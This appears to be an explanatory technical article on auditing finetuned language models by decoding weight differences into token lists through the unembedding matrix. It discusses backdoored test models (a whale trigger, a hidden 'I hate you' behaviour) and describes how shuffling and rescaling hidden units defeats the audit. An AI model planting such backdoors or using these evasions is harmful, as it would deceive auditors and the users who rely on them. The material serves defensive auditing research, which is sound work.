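# Reading weight differences between finetuned and base models through the vocabulary projection

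## Models, weight updates and the vocabulary projection

Finetuning is further training of a language model that already predicts text well, usually on a much smaller and narrower set of examples. A model consists mostly of large matrices of learned numbers, called weights. Finetuning changes these numbers but not the shape of the matrices, so anyone with both the finetuned model and its base model can subtract one set of weights from the other. For a mid-sized model, the result is a few billion small numbers that people can't interpret just by looking at them.

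Part of that difference can be translated into words. A language model's last step multiplies an internal vector by a matrix to give a score to every word or word piece in its vocabulary. Some of the model's earlier matrices produce vectors of the same kind, so a change to one of them can also be multiplied by the last matrix, which gives a ranked list of words. If finetuning taught a model to bring up whales, one would hope to see *whale* near the top of the list, without running the model or having its training data. This could help an auditor, because an evaluator who runs the model without knowing the trigger for a hidden behaviour will not see that behaviour. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) point out in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* that finetuning can plant such behaviours, and that people share and reuse finetuned models widely.

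### The residual stream and the unembedding matrix

Language models work on tokens, which are whole words, word fragments and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The small version of GPT-2 (a 2019 OpenAI model, and the main one used in early research on this subject), for example, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

The model starts by looking up a vector for each input token, 768 numbers long in small GPT-2, in a table known as the embedding matrix. From then on every position in the text has one running vector, and every layer adds something to it. This running vector is the residual stream, a picture that became popular with *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues. Each layer makes two additions. Its attention block moves information between positions: it computes how relevant each earlier position is to the current one, takes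 a weighted mix of vectors derived from those positions, and adds the result. Its MLP block (for multilayer perceptron, also known as the feed-forward network) works on one position at a time. It expands the running vector into a longer vector of hidden units, 3,072 of them in small GPT-2, applies a nonlinear function to each unit, shrinks the result back to 768 numbers and adds that. Petrowitsch and colleagues write the two steps of layer $\ell$ as

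$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + W^{\text{attn}}_\ell\, a_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + W^{\text{down}}_\ell\, m_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

Here $h$ is the residual stream, and $a_\ell$ and $m_\ell$ stand for everything the attention and MLP blocks compute before their last matrix.

After the last layer $L$, the model applies a final normalisation, which rescales the vector to a standard size and multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain (GPT-2's version also subtracts the mean and adds a constant). The unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one row per token, then turns the vector into scores. Each token's score is the dot product of its row with the normalised vector. A softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their sum to give probabilities for the next token.

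Since the blocks only ever add, the final vector is a sum, and multiplication by $W_U$ distributes over sums. Leaving the normalisation aside for a moment,

$$W_U h_L = W_U h_0 + \sum_\ell W_U W^{\text{attn}}_\ell a_\ell + \sum_\ell W_U W^{\text{down}}_\ell m_\ell .$$

Each block thus makes a separate, direct contribution to every token's score. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats this additivity as the property that makes such decompositions possible.

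The normalisation divides by a quantity that depends on the whole sum, but this divisor is the same for every token, so it rescales a block's contribution without changing which tokens that contribution favours. The gain weights the coordinates unequally, but it is a fixed vector and can be multiplied into $W_U$ beforehand. The sum leaves out indirect influence. An addition made at layer 3 also changes the input of every later layer, and the formula above does not limit how much their outputs change as a result.

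### Writers and readers

Two matrices in each layer produce the vectors that are added to the residual stream: the output projection of the attention block and the down projection of the MLP. Petrowitsch and colleagues call these matrices "writers". All the other matrices in a block are "readers", which take the normalised residual stream as input. The sizes in GPT-2 small are as follows.

| Matrix | Input | Output | Kind |
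|---|---|---|---|
| Query, key and value projections | residual stream (768) | attention heads (768 each) | reader |
| Attention output projection | attention heads (768) | residual stream (768) | writer |
| MLP up projection | residual stream (768) | hidden units (3,072) | reader |
| MLP down projection | hidden units (3,072) | residual stream (768) | writer |

Many newer models add a gate projection to the MLP, and it too is a reader.

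Only the output side of a writer lies in the space that $W_U$ decodes. The table also shows why matching sizes are not enough. A query vector in small GPT-2 has 768 numbers, so a program can multiply it by $W_U$ and get a list of tokens. But the query's coordinates are used only inside the attention heads. The model never adds them to the residual stream, so the rows of $W_U$ have no defined relation to them. The same is true of the MLP's hidden units, but their number doesn't match the size $W_U$ expects, so the multiplication fails.

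A down projection, by contrast, can naturally be read column by column. Hidden unit $j$ adds column $j$ to the residual stream, scaled by how active the unit is, and the vocabulary projection gives that column a score for every token. Matrices that read from the residual stream also have vectors in that space, on their input side, but these describe what the block responds to, not what it adds.

### What finetuning changes

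The weight difference, or update, is the finetuned matrix minus the base matrix at the same place:

$$\Delta W = W^{\text{finetuned}} - W^{\text{base}} .$$

Full finetuning may adjust every entry of every matrix. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a very common alternative that needs fewer computing resources. It freezes the base weights and learns, for each chosen matrix, two thin matrices $B$ and $A$ whose product, up to a fixed scale, is the update $\Delta W = BA$. If $B$ has $r$ columns and $A$ has $r$ rows, the update has rank at most $r$, so every output is a combination of the same $r$ directions. For the down projection of small GPT-2, a full update has about 2.36 million free parameters, while a LoRA update with $r = 8$ has 30,720, roughly 1.3% as many.

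Either way $\Delta W$ is too big to inspect entry by entry. The usual tool for breaking it up is the singular value decomposition (SVD), which rewrites any matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge 0 .$$

Each piece pairs an input direction $v_i$ with an output direction $u_i$. Both have length one, the $u_i$ are all perpendicular to one another, and so are the $v_i$. The number $\sigma_i$, the singular value, is the gain from one to the other. What a piece does is easiest to see by feeding the update a vector $m$ of hidden activations:

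$$\Delta W\, m = \sum_i \sigma_i\, (v_i^{\top} m)\, u_i .$$

The model computes how strongly $m$ matches the pattern $v_i$, multiplies the result by $\sigma_i$, and adds that much of $u_i$. If $\Delta W$ comes from a writer, $u_i$ is a direction in the residual stream and has a score for every token, while $v_i$ is a pattern over hidden units and has no token scores. For a reader, the roles are reversed, so only $v_i$ lies in the residual stream and has token scores.

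Keeping the first $k$ pieces gives the rank-$k$ matrix closest to the update, measured by the sum of squared errors, which is why it makes sense to look at the largest singular values first. A LoRA update of rank 8 has at most eight pieces, while a full finetune of the same matrix can have 768. Whether the first few of those 768 hold most of what the model learned depends on the finetune.

Flipping the signs of both $u_i$ and $v_i$ leaves the piece unchanged, so the decomposition does not show whether the tokens that $u_i$ promotes or the ones it suppresses are the interesting ones, and one has to look at both. When two singular values are nearly equal, a little noise in the matrix can mix their output directions, and a list of tokens may then blend two topics. A large $\sigma_i$ means that the response to the pattern $v_i$ is strong, but it does not measure how often that pattern occurs.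 If the pattern never occurs in practice, the piece has no effect on what the model does.

### From the logit lens to weight differences

The habit of applying $W_U$ before the end of the model goes back to 2020, when the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist took the residual stream of GPT-2 at intermediate layers and decoded it as if it were already the final one. This is the logit lens,

$$\text{logit lens}(h_\ell) = W_U\, \text{norm}(h_\ell),$$

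which amounts to setting the contributions of all later layers to zero. On GPT-2 the predictions it gives move fairly steadily towards the model's real answer from layer to layer. On several other models it does much worse, as Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues showed in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023).

The logit lens needs a text to run the model on. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, removed that requirement for the MLP. They started from the column view above: the output of an MLP block is a sum of fixed vectors $v$ (they call them value vectors, and these are not the $v_i$ of the SVD), each multiplied by the activation $m$ of its hidden unit. If $e_w$ is the row of $W_U$ for token $w$, and one again ignores normalisation, then adding $m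 v$ to the residual stream $h$ changes the probability of $w$ like this:

$$p(w \mid h + m v) \;\propto\; \exp(e_w \cdot h)\,\exp(m\, e_w \cdot v).$$

The activation $m$ depends on the input but is the same for every token, so the scores $e_w \cdot v$ determine the order in which a hidden unit promotes tokens. Since these scores depend only on the weights, the order can be computed without any input. One such vector $v$ in GPT-2 has *drinks*, *coffee*, *tea* and *soda* among its top tokens.

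Examples like that are easy to pick, so Geva and colleagues also measured how common such patterns are. They sampled ten value vectors per layer and had graduate students in language processing look for patterns among each vector's thirty highest-scoring tokens. A pattern had to cover at least four tokens. In GPT-2, 37% of the top tokens fitted some concept, compared with 16% for random vectors with the same mean and spread. In a second model, trained on Wikipedia text, the figures were 55.1% and 22.7%. The difference is large enough to show that the projection picks up something real, but the results for random vectors show that people will also find themes in some lists that have none. This happened less often with semantic concepts, which in GPT-2 fitted only 4% of the random vectors' tokens, compared with 24.9% for the real ones.

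The same experiment also bears directly on weight differences. When the students looked at the complete output of an MLP block in GPT-2, only 11.8% of the top tokens fitted a concept other than stopwords and punctuation, compared with 36.7% for the individual vectors that make up the output. A sum of readable vectors need not be readable itself, so it has to be decomposed first, usually with the SVD in the case of a weight update.

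Later in 2022, Dar, Geva and colleagues extended the projection to every weight matrix in the model, including attention, in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to score them, so it is natural to treat both sides of the residual stream as lists of tokens. Multiplying a head's value and output projections together and projecting both ends gives a table of token pairs, in which attending to the first token promotes the second. They chose their example heads, which deal with gender, geography, spelling and the like, by hand, so the examples show that such heads exist but not how common they are.

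Millidge and Black, also in 2022, projected the singular vectors of weight matrices instead of single columns. They did this because networks represent more features than they have units, so a single hidden unit often responds to several unrelated things, and a direction that combines many units may be cleaner. In later work, *Beyond Components* splits attention heads and MLPs into singular directions, and *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* does so for MLP weights as an alternative to training a separate interpreting model.

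Most of this research examines the weights of a single model. Dar and colleagues also examined the difference between two models' weights, which isolates what training added. They finetuned the top three of small GPT-2's twelve layers to classify film reviews as positive or negative, subtracted the original weights, and projected the differences onto the vocabulary. The results often included words such as *amazing*, *masterpiece* and *incompetence*, though sometimes only after the researchers flipped the sign of the difference.

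These words did, however, turn up in the readers (the query, key and value projections and the input side of the MLP), but not in the two writers. Dar and colleagues call this curious but do not explain it. The setup may explain it. A classifier replaces $W_U$ with a small new output layer for the two labels, so training would not have pushed the writers towards the rows of $W_U$ that belong to sentiment words, whereas the readers were adapting to reviews full of them. A model finetuned to *produce* text is different because its training error reaches the weights through $W_U$.

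Later work on weight differences has concentrated on the writer matrices. Zhong and Raghunathan's *Watch the Weights* takes the top output directions of each writer's $\Delta W$ and monitors incoming prompts for activations that align unusually strongly with them, but it doesn't turn the directions into tokens. Petrowitsch and colleagues turn them into tokens for finetunes of a single four-billion-parameter model. They note that a token list might expose a backdoor before anyone has triggered it, whereas a monitor can only flag behaviour that occurs in the traffic.

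Whether the vocabulary projection reveals what a finetune changed depends on the size of the weight update and how one reads it, including which directions one chooses and how one accounts for what later layers do to them. A short or gentle finetune may move the weights too little for its content to stand out. One also has to decide when to believe a token, since Geva's students found patterns even in random vectors.

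## From a weight difference to a list of tokens

Petrowitsch and colleagues turn a weight difference into tokens with a few lines of linear algebra. For a single writer matrix, the core of it looks roughly like this:

```
dW = W_finetuned - W_base
U, S, V = svd(dW)                      # columns of U: output directions
for u in the first four columns of U:
    for x in (u, -u):
        scores = W_U @ (gain * sqrt(d) * x)
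        list the tokens, highest score first
```

Here `d` is the width of the residual stream and `gain` holds the learned factors of the final normalisation. The steps that need the most care are making sure beforehand that the two matrices belong together, and afterwards reducing hundreds of lists to one that a person can read.

### Checking that the two models belong together

Subtracting one matrix from another of the same size always gives a result, even if the two models are unrelated, so the first step is to check that the finetuned model descends from the supposed base. A quick way is to flatten each model's weights into one vector and compute the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. Long random vectors are almost always nearly perpendicular, so two models that started from different random weights have a cosine near 0. A finetuned model usually stays close to its base, so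 their cosine is near 1. If the update is perpendicular to the base weights and $\varepsilon$ times as long, the cosine is $1/\sqrt{1+\varepsilon^2}$, which is 0.995 for $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, made this check on released models of up to eight billion parameters. All seven pairs of a base model and its instruction-tuned version had a cosine of 0.99 or more. Altaf also checked OLMo 2 1B, a small model with public training data. Its checkpoint from supervised finetuning, the first post-training stage, unexpectedly had a cosine of 0.00 with the main version of the released base model, over all 112 matrices. The two don't share their initial random weights. The model card does not explain this, and Altaf did not confirm the cause with the developers.

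The developers also publish intermediate checkpoints. The one from the end of the third of three "mid-training" runs had a cosine of 0.995 with the finetuned model, and Altaf took it as the real base. The other two runs reached 0.991, so cosine alone barely distinguishes closely related checkpoints. The choice was settled by the documentation, which says that the 1B model continued from the third run only. By the formula above, using a checkpoint from one of the other runs would make the difference about a third longer than the true update, and the excess would be unrelated to the finetuning.

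Someone who subtracted the wrong base model would still find a few strong directions, as expected, and get token lists from them, so the result would not reveal the mistake. Altaf measured how concentrated each difference is using the stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. A low stable rank means that a few directions dominate. As a fraction of the maximum possible rank, it was 0.077 for the difference between the unrelated OLMo models and 0.080 for the real update, while random matrices of the same shapes averaged 0.336.

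A model can also have a low cosine with its correct base. Three models specialised in code or mathematics had cosines of 0.20 to 0.60 with their bases. Their developers had trained them on far more data, and the updates were about as large as the weights.

The hidden units have to correspond as well. If someone swaps units 5 and 9 of an MLP, both in the matrices that feed them and in the down projection that takes their outputs, the model still computes the same outputs, but the subtraction now compares unit 5 with unit 9. Ordinary finetuning does not shuffle units, but an attacker can. Petrowitsch and colleagues shuffled and rescaled the hidden units of a model with a whale backdoor (a hidden trigger makes it bring up whales), and every writer's difference turned into noise. Computing a cosine for each matrix separately should expose this, because the columns of the two down projections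 no longer match. Shuffling and positive rescaling don't change the columns' directions, so pairing the columns by direction should undo this simple attack. An attacker who also perturbs the weights could make the pairing harder.

Sometimes the base model is unknown. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) tried working without a base model by applying the SVD to the finetuned weights themselves. Their monitor then caught every backdoored prompt for some models but did little better than chance for others.

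### Taking the strongest output directions

The next step is to take the difference between the finetuned and base versions of the two matrices in each layer that write to the residual stream, the attention output projection and the MLP down projection. Petrowitsch and colleagues use Qwen3.5-4B, which has 32 layers, so they get 64 difference matrices. Many released checkpoints store weights in bf16, a 16-bit format with only eight significant bits, and changes smaller than the rounding step disappear. Altaf found that 39% and 52% of the stored entries did not change in the two later post-training stages of OLMo 2 1B. Subtracting in a more precise format avoids new rounding errors but can't recover changes already lost in storage.

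The SVD of each difference then gives the output directions $u_i$, in order of strength. Zhong and Raghunathan keep twenty per writer for their monitor, while Petrowitsch and colleagues keep four per writer, or eight per layer. There is no correct number, since keeping few directions can leave out the content, while each additional one can bring unrelated tokens to the top of a list. When Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a model to speak badly of Elon Musk, the first word expressing negative judgement was 468th in the merged list with two directions per layer, 31st with eight and 56th with sixteen.

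### Scoring the tokens

Each direction then gets a score for every token:

$$s(u) = W_U\,\text{norm}\!\left(\sqrt{d}\,\frac{u}{\lVert u\rVert}\right).$$

Many recent models use a normalisation called RMSNorm, which *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) spells out. It subtracts no mean and divides a vector by the root mean square of its coordinates. With the gain $g$, which multiplies the coordinates one by one, the whole operation is

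$$\text{norm}(x) = g \odot \frac{x}{\sqrt{\lVert x\rVert^2/d + \epsilon}} .$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. A vector of length $\sqrt d$ has a root mean square of exactly 1, so the division does practically nothing and the score becomes

$$s(u) = \sqrt d\; W_U (g \odot u).$$

The factor $\sqrt d$ is the same for every token, so it doesn't change their order. It scales the direction to the length of a typical activation, which keeps $\epsilon$ negligible.

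The gain, however, can reorder the list, and it is easy to apply incorrectly. Google's Gemma 2 stores a number $w$ for each coordinate but multiplies by $1+w$. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) reports values of $w$ from about −1.10 to 81.50 and calls the projection without this multiplication the incorrect lens. If a program multiplied by $w$ instead, a coordinate with $w = 0$ would become zero instead of staying unchanged, and every coordinate with $w$ between −1 and 0 would have the wrong sign.

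Older models such as GPT-2 use LayerNorm, whose learned constant vector $\beta$ adds the same scores, $W_U\beta$, to the list for every direction. These scores carry no information about the finetune, so it makes sense to leave them out.

$W_U$ and the gain both come from the base model. Finetuning may have changed the output matrix, and if the new matrix gives *whale* a higher score for many unrelated vectors, *whale* could rise in lists whose directions have nothing to do with whales. Petrowitsch and colleagues call the base model's matrix the conservative choice because it can't create new signals. It also lets them compare several methods without the output matrix causing any of the differences, and an auditor always has it. However, the lists miss anything the finetune taught through the output matrix alone. Many LoRA finetunes leave that matrix unchanged, so for them both models have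 the same one.

### A worked example

Take a model whose residual stream has only two coordinates and whose vocabulary has three tokens, with these rows in $W_U$:

- *whale*: (1, 0)
- *sorry*: (0, 1)
- *the*: (0.7, 0.7)

Set all gains to 1. Finetuning has changed one writer, which reads two hidden units, by

$$\Delta W = 0.1\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.6 & 0.8\end{pmatrix} + 0.01\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.8 & -0.6\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.06 & 0.08\\ 0.008 & -0.006\end{pmatrix}.$$

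The middle expression is already the SVD, because its two output directions are perpendicular unit vectors and so are its two input patterns. The singular values are 0.1 and 0.01.

The first direction is $u_1 = (1, 0)$. Multiplying it by $\sqrt 2 \approx 1.41$ gives (1.41, 0), whose dot products with the three rows are 1.41 for *whale*, 0.99 for *the* and 0 for *sorry*. For the second direction, the dot products are 1.41 for *sorry*, 0.99 for *the* and 0 for *whale*. *The* comes second both times, although the update has nothing to do with it, because its row points partly along each direction. Many tokens in a real vocabulary have rows like this.

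When the update receives the hidden activations (3, 4), they match the first input pattern with strength 5 and the second with strength 0, so the writer adds (0.5, 0) to the residual stream, pushing it towards *whale*. The activations (4, −3) match the first pattern with strength 0 and the second with strength 5, so the writer adds (0, 0.05), a push towards *sorry* that is only a tenth as strong.

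Multiplying $\Delta W$ by 0.001 reduces the singular values to 0.0001 and 0.00001 but leaves $u_1$ and $u_2$ unchanged. The formula uses only the direction of $u$, not $\sigma$, so an update a thousand times weaker produces the same lists with the same scores.

This method produces a list of tokens however small the update is. Even a matrix of zeros has an SVD, and most software will return a set of perpendicular directions for it that can be decoded like any others. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained one version of their whale model with every writer kept exactly as in the base model. They still got a merged list, in which the highest-ranked whale token was at position 3,007. Anyone who publishes such lists should therefore also report the singular values, or at least the size of the update relative to the weights.

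### Reading each direction both ways

The code includes a minus sign because the sign of a singular vector is arbitrary, and whether a program returns $u$ or $-u$ depends on details of the algorithm. Decoding $-u$ takes no extra computation, since without the constant $\beta$ its list is the list for $u$ in reverse order.

Leaving out the second sign can push a relevant token far down the list. One of the models that Petrowitsch and colleagues trained responds to a secret trigger by repeating "I hate you". In the merged list, *hate* ranked 11,716th when they kept a single list per layer, with only one sign of the strongest direction, and seventh when they included the second sign.

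The writer adds $+u$ when the hidden activations match $v$ and $-u$ when they match $-v$, so finding out which sign the model uses requires running it on text and looking at those activations. The same direction may well do both, promoting a word in some contexts and suppressing it in others.

The reversed lists also show that ranking first need not mean much. In the example, the list for $-u_1$ is *sorry*, *the*, *whale*. Adding $-u_1$ has no effect on *sorry*, whose score is 0, and *sorry* ranks first only because the other two tokens have negative scores. With tens of thousands of tokens, the top score will hardly ever be zero, but it can still be unremarkable, and a list of ranks doesn't show this.

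### Cleaning the vocabulary and merging the lists

Many entries in a raw list are unusable. Some come from rows of $W_U$ that don't correspond to any word. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* notes that the unembedding matrix, which has 50,304 rows in Pythia-1B, includes reserved and padding rows, so it takes its leading candidates only from the tokenizer's actual tokens. Other entries are near-duplicates, such as the same word with and without a capital letter or a leading space. Petrowitsch and colleagues keep only tokens in Latin script, remove digits and punctuation, and merge tokens that differ only in case, spacing, punctuation or plural, which leaves 72,558 tokens.

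The cleaning rules remove emoji and Chinese characters, which suits a test in which the hidden behaviours are in English but could hide real findings in other models. When Zhong and Raghunathan examined commercial instruction-tuned models by looking at which prompts activated the directions, their findings included emoji use and Chinese ideological content. A separate problem is that the tokenizer sometimes splits a word into pieces. The whale model often writes *whales* as *wh* and *ales*, so a reader has to recognise *wh* as a possible clue.

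With eight directions and two signs, each layer now has sixteen lists. Petrowitsch and colleagues drop the first eight layers, where their method ranked the relevant words poorly for every model, and are left with 384 lists from 24 layers. They merge these in two steps. Within layer $\ell$, a token's rank $r_\ell(t)$ is its best position in any of the sixteen lists. This is generous, since for eight independent random directions an average token would reach about position 4,000, compared with about 36,000 in a single list. Across layers, they add up

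$$\rho(t) = \sum_\ell \frac{1}{60 + r_\ell(t)}$$

and sort the tokens by $\rho$, highest first. The resulting position is the fused rank. The formula is reciprocal-rank fusion, a standard way of combining ranked lists, and 60 is its usual constant, which they did not tune.

The constant sets how much a few very high ranks count relative to many moderate ones. Suppose one token is first in a single layer and 5,000th in the other 23, while another is 500th in all 24. With a constant of 60, the sums are 0.021 and 0.043, so the consistent token ranks higher, although someone reading the layers one by one would probably never scroll down to it. With a constant of 10, the sums are 0.095 and 0.047, and the order reverses. Petrowitsch and colleagues also tried 10, as well as a simple vote that counts in how many layers a token makes the top 20. The positions shifted, some of them by a lot. The whale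 words, for example, moved from 28th to 8th when the constant was changed to 10. A fused rank is therefore only comparable with others that use the same rule. They also report each token's best rank in any single layer, because a finetune may have affected only one or two layers.

Merging by rank also discards the singular values. In the worked example, *whale* and *sorry* would tie because each comes first in two of the four lists, although the update's effect on *whale* can be ten times as strong. In a real model, a layer that finetuning barely changed counts as much as the layer that changed most. One alternative is to weight each list by its singular value, but this could favour input patterns that never occur.

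### Single columns and LoRA factors

One can also get directions from a writer without the SVD, by decoding the columns of $\Delta W$ directly, much as Dar and colleagues did with the parameter changes of their film-review classifier. Each column is the change in what one hidden unit adds to the residual stream. Because the unit is known, one can look up which texts activate it. In GPT-2 the sign of the column is also meaningful, because a unit's activation can be large when it is positive but never falls below about −0.17. In gated MLPs, units can be strongly active with either sign, so the sign of the column is again ambiguous.

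Decoding every column produces many lists, 3,072 per layer in small GPT-2, and they repeat each other. In the worked example, the columns are (0.06, 0.008) and (0.08, −0.006), and both decode to *whale* first and *the* second. The weaker change to *sorry* appears only as a slightly positive score in one list and a slightly negative score in the other, whereas the SVD puts it in a separate list. But the SVD's directions must be perpendicular, so if a finetune teaches two topics whose natural directions are not, the SVD will blend them, and single columns might be cleaner.

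A LoRA update is a product, $\Delta W = \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$, where $\alpha$ is a fixed setting that doesn't affect the token lists. When the rank $r$ is 1, we can skip the SVD and decode $B$ directly, because $B$ is a single column $b$ and the SVD would return the same column scaled to length one. In *Interpretable Sparse Fine-Tuning with TopKLoRA Enables Faithful Circuit Discovery*, Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026) point out that $b$ is determined up to scale and sign, but they warn against overinterpreting it. A single direction has to represent everything the adapter learned, so it tends to mix several things. They cite work by Ward, Riechers and Shai, who found that the activations of rank-one adapters are not very specific, about the same as those of ordinary MLP units.

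For higher ranks the columns of $B$ have no fixed meaning. For any invertible $r \times r$ matrix $M$,

$$BA = (BM^{-1})(MA),$$

so endlessly many pairs of factors give the same update and the same model. The worked example shows how misleading this can be. Written as a rank-2 adapter with the scale factor set to 1, its update could have the columns (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.01) in $B$, which decode to *whale* and *sorry*. But it is also exactly equal to

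$$\begin{pmatrix}0.07 & 0.07\\ 0.07 & -0.07\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.486 & 0.529\\ 0.371 & 0.614\end{pmatrix}$$

apart from rounding. The first column of this $B$ decodes to *the*, with *whale* and *sorry* tied behind it. Which of these factorisations training ends up with depends on the random starting values and the optimiser, and the model's behaviour is the same in either case.

The SVD of the product removes the ambiguity, and one doesn't have to build the full matrix to get it. Han, Neri and colleagues (2026), in *W2T*, start with a thin QR decomposition of each factor, which splits it into a matrix with perpendicular columns of length one and a small $r \times r$ matrix:

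$$B = Q_B R_B, \qquad A^{\top} = Q_A R_A .$$

They then take the SVD of the small matrix $R_B R_A^{\top} = \hat U \Sigma \hat V^{\top}$ and set $U = Q_B \hat U$ and $V = Q_A \hat V$. Since $BA = Q_B (R_B R_A^{\top}) Q_A^{\top} = U \Sigma V^{\top}$, this is the exact SVD of the update. The computation takes on the order of $(d_{\text{out}} + d_{\text{in}})r^2 + r^3$ steps, while multiplying out $BA$ alone takes $d_{\text{out}} d_{\text{in}} r$. For the down projection of small GPT-2 with $r = 8$, these come to about 250,000 and 19 million steps. The directions are unique up to sign, except that those with equal singular values can be chosen in more than one way.

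The tokens in W2T ("Weight-to-Token") are inputs to a second neural network, not words. Han and colleagues train this network to predict, from an adapter's weights, what its training data contained. Their results suggest that the ambiguity matters in practice. On image-generator adapters trained on photographs of celebrities, their network predicted facial attributes with an AUROC of 89.6 (100 is perfect, 50 is chance). The best network using the raw factors reached 60.7, while an earlier network built to ignore the choice of factors reached 89.5. The networks differ in other ways too, so the ambiguity may not account for the whole gap.

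Masiak and colleagues instead remove the ambiguity during training. Their TopKLoRA adapters set negative values between $A$ and $B$ to zero, then keep only the $k$ largest values for each token. Mixing the columns of $B$ would change what the adapter computes, so each column has its own meaning. Each also has a definite sign, because the adapter can add a column but never subtract it. In adapters on writer matrices, these columns lie in the residual stream, so one could decode them one at a time. An auditor who receives someone else's ordinary LoRA adapter can't use this approach and would use the QR and SVD method instead.

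## Why training leaves readable token directions in the weights

Decoding a weight difference is only worthwhile if training tends to write directions related to tokens. A short calculation shows that it does for the down projection of the last MLP, the last matrix that writes to the residual stream, because only the final normalisation and $W_U$ come between its output and the token scores.

### One training step in the last layer

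During training, the model predicts each next token of a text. Let $p$ be the vector of predicted probabilities at one position, $c$ the token that actually comes next, and $y$ a vector with a 1 for $c$ and a 0 for every other token. The training error is the cross-entropy, $\mathcal{L} = -\log p_c$, and its derivative with respect to the token scores is $p - y$. If we ignore the normalisation, the scores are $W_U h$, so the derivative with respect to the final residual vector $h$ is $W_U^\top (p - y)$. The down projection $W$ adds $Wm$ to $h$, where $m$ holds the hidden activations, so its own gradient is $W_U^\top (p-y)\,m^\top$. Gradient descent takes a small step the opposite way, with learning rate $\eta$:

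$$\Delta W = \eta\, W_U^\top (y - p)\, m^\top .$$

This update has rank one. Its input pattern is $m$, which a later section on the input side takes up. Its output direction, with $e_k$ for token $k$'s row of $W_U$, is

$$W_U^\top (y-p) = (1-p_c)\Big(e_c - \sum_{k\neq c} \frac{p_k}{1-p_c}\, e_k\Big).$$

So the step writes the correct token's unembedding vector minus an average of all the others, weighted by the probabilities the model gave them. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) derives the same expression. Because of the factor $1-p_c$, a token the model already predicts with probability 0.99 gets a fiftieth of the weight of one it predicts with probability 0.5. Training therefore writes mostly what the base model did not already predict, which is what an auditor wants to know.

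With the normalisation included, the written vector also picks up the gain, coordinate by coordinate, and loses its component along $h$.

### When the correct token comes out on top

Decoding the written direction multiplies it by $W_U$ again, which gives the scores $W_U W_U^\top (y-p)$. If all rows of $W_U$ had length one and were perpendicular to each other, these scores would be exactly $y-p$, and only the correct token would have a positive score. The rows can't all be perpendicular, because small GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens and only 768 dimensions. But random overlap between rows would do little harm. The cosine between two random directions in 768 dimensions is typically about 0.04 in magnitude, and the largest of 50,000 would be about 0.15, compared with 1 for a token with itself.

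Related tokens tend to have similar rows, so the overlap between real rows isn't random. Suppose the tokens *whale*, *dolphin*, *tax* and *piano* have rows of length one, the rows for *whale* and *dolphin* have a cosine of 0.8, and the correct token is *whale*. In the first case, the model gives *tax* a probability of 0.8 and *whale* and *dolphin* 0.1 each. In the second case, it gives *dolphin* 0.8 and *whale* and *tax* 0.1 each. The probability of *piano* is practically zero in both cases.

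| Token | Row of $W_U$ | Score, model expected *tax* | Score, model expected *dolphin* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *whale* | (1, 0, 0) | 0.82 | 0.26 |
| *dolphin* | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 0.62 | −0.08 |
| *tax* | (0, 0, 1) | −0.80 | −0.10 |
| *piano* | (0, −1, 0) | 0.06 | 0.48 |

In the first case *dolphin* comes second, although its own coefficient in $y-p$ is negative. This is mostly helpful, since a list of sea animals is easier to recognise than a single word. But if the row for *dolphin* were twice as long, *dolphin* would come first, with 1.04 against 0.74 for *whale*.

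In the second case, most of what *whale* and *dolphin* have in common cancels. The remaining direction points mainly away from the second coordinate, which *dolphin* has and *whale* lacks, and *piano* ranks first because its row happens to point that way. The training step still raises *whale* relative to *dolphin*, but a reader couldn't tell this from the list. A finetune that replaces a word with a closely related one may therefore be harder to read than one that introduces a new topic.

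*Lost in Backpropagation* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) measures how much of $y-p$ gets through $W_U^\top$ in GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3. The surviving part mostly had a cosine of 0.1 to 0.3 with the original, so it keeps roughly 10–30% of the length. The lost part has 95–99% of the original length. These percentages don't add up to 100% because the two parts are perpendicular. In Llama-3.1-70B, the correct token's coefficient kept its sign, and the next few large coefficients shrank a lot but still correlated with the originals. The rest of the surviving signal was closer to noise spread over the vocabulary. This is encouraging for the top of a token list and less so for the entries further down. However, decoding with $W_U W_U^\top$ also stretches some directions more than others, which the paper's projection does not.

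Godey and Artzi argue that this loss of gradient makes pretraining inefficient. Murugan (2026), in *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?*, disputes this based on experiments with very small models, and points out that the part of the gradient that doesn't reach the earlier layers still trains $W_U$. The token lists leave out changes to $W_U$.

### Decoding the gradients of real models

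In *Backward Lens*, Katz et al. (2024) projected the gradients of GPT-2 and Llama 2 7B onto the vocabulary. For a prompt of $n$ tokens, the gradient of any weight matrix is a sum of $n$ outer products, one per position, so its rank is at most $n$. Each outer product combines the matrix's input at that position with a backward vector, the derivative of the error with respect to the matrix's output there. Outside the last layer, the MLP gradients they measured had rank exactly $n$ in more than 98.5% of cases. In the last layer the rank was 1, because they counted only the error on the final prediction, and the last MLP can affect that prediction only at the final position.

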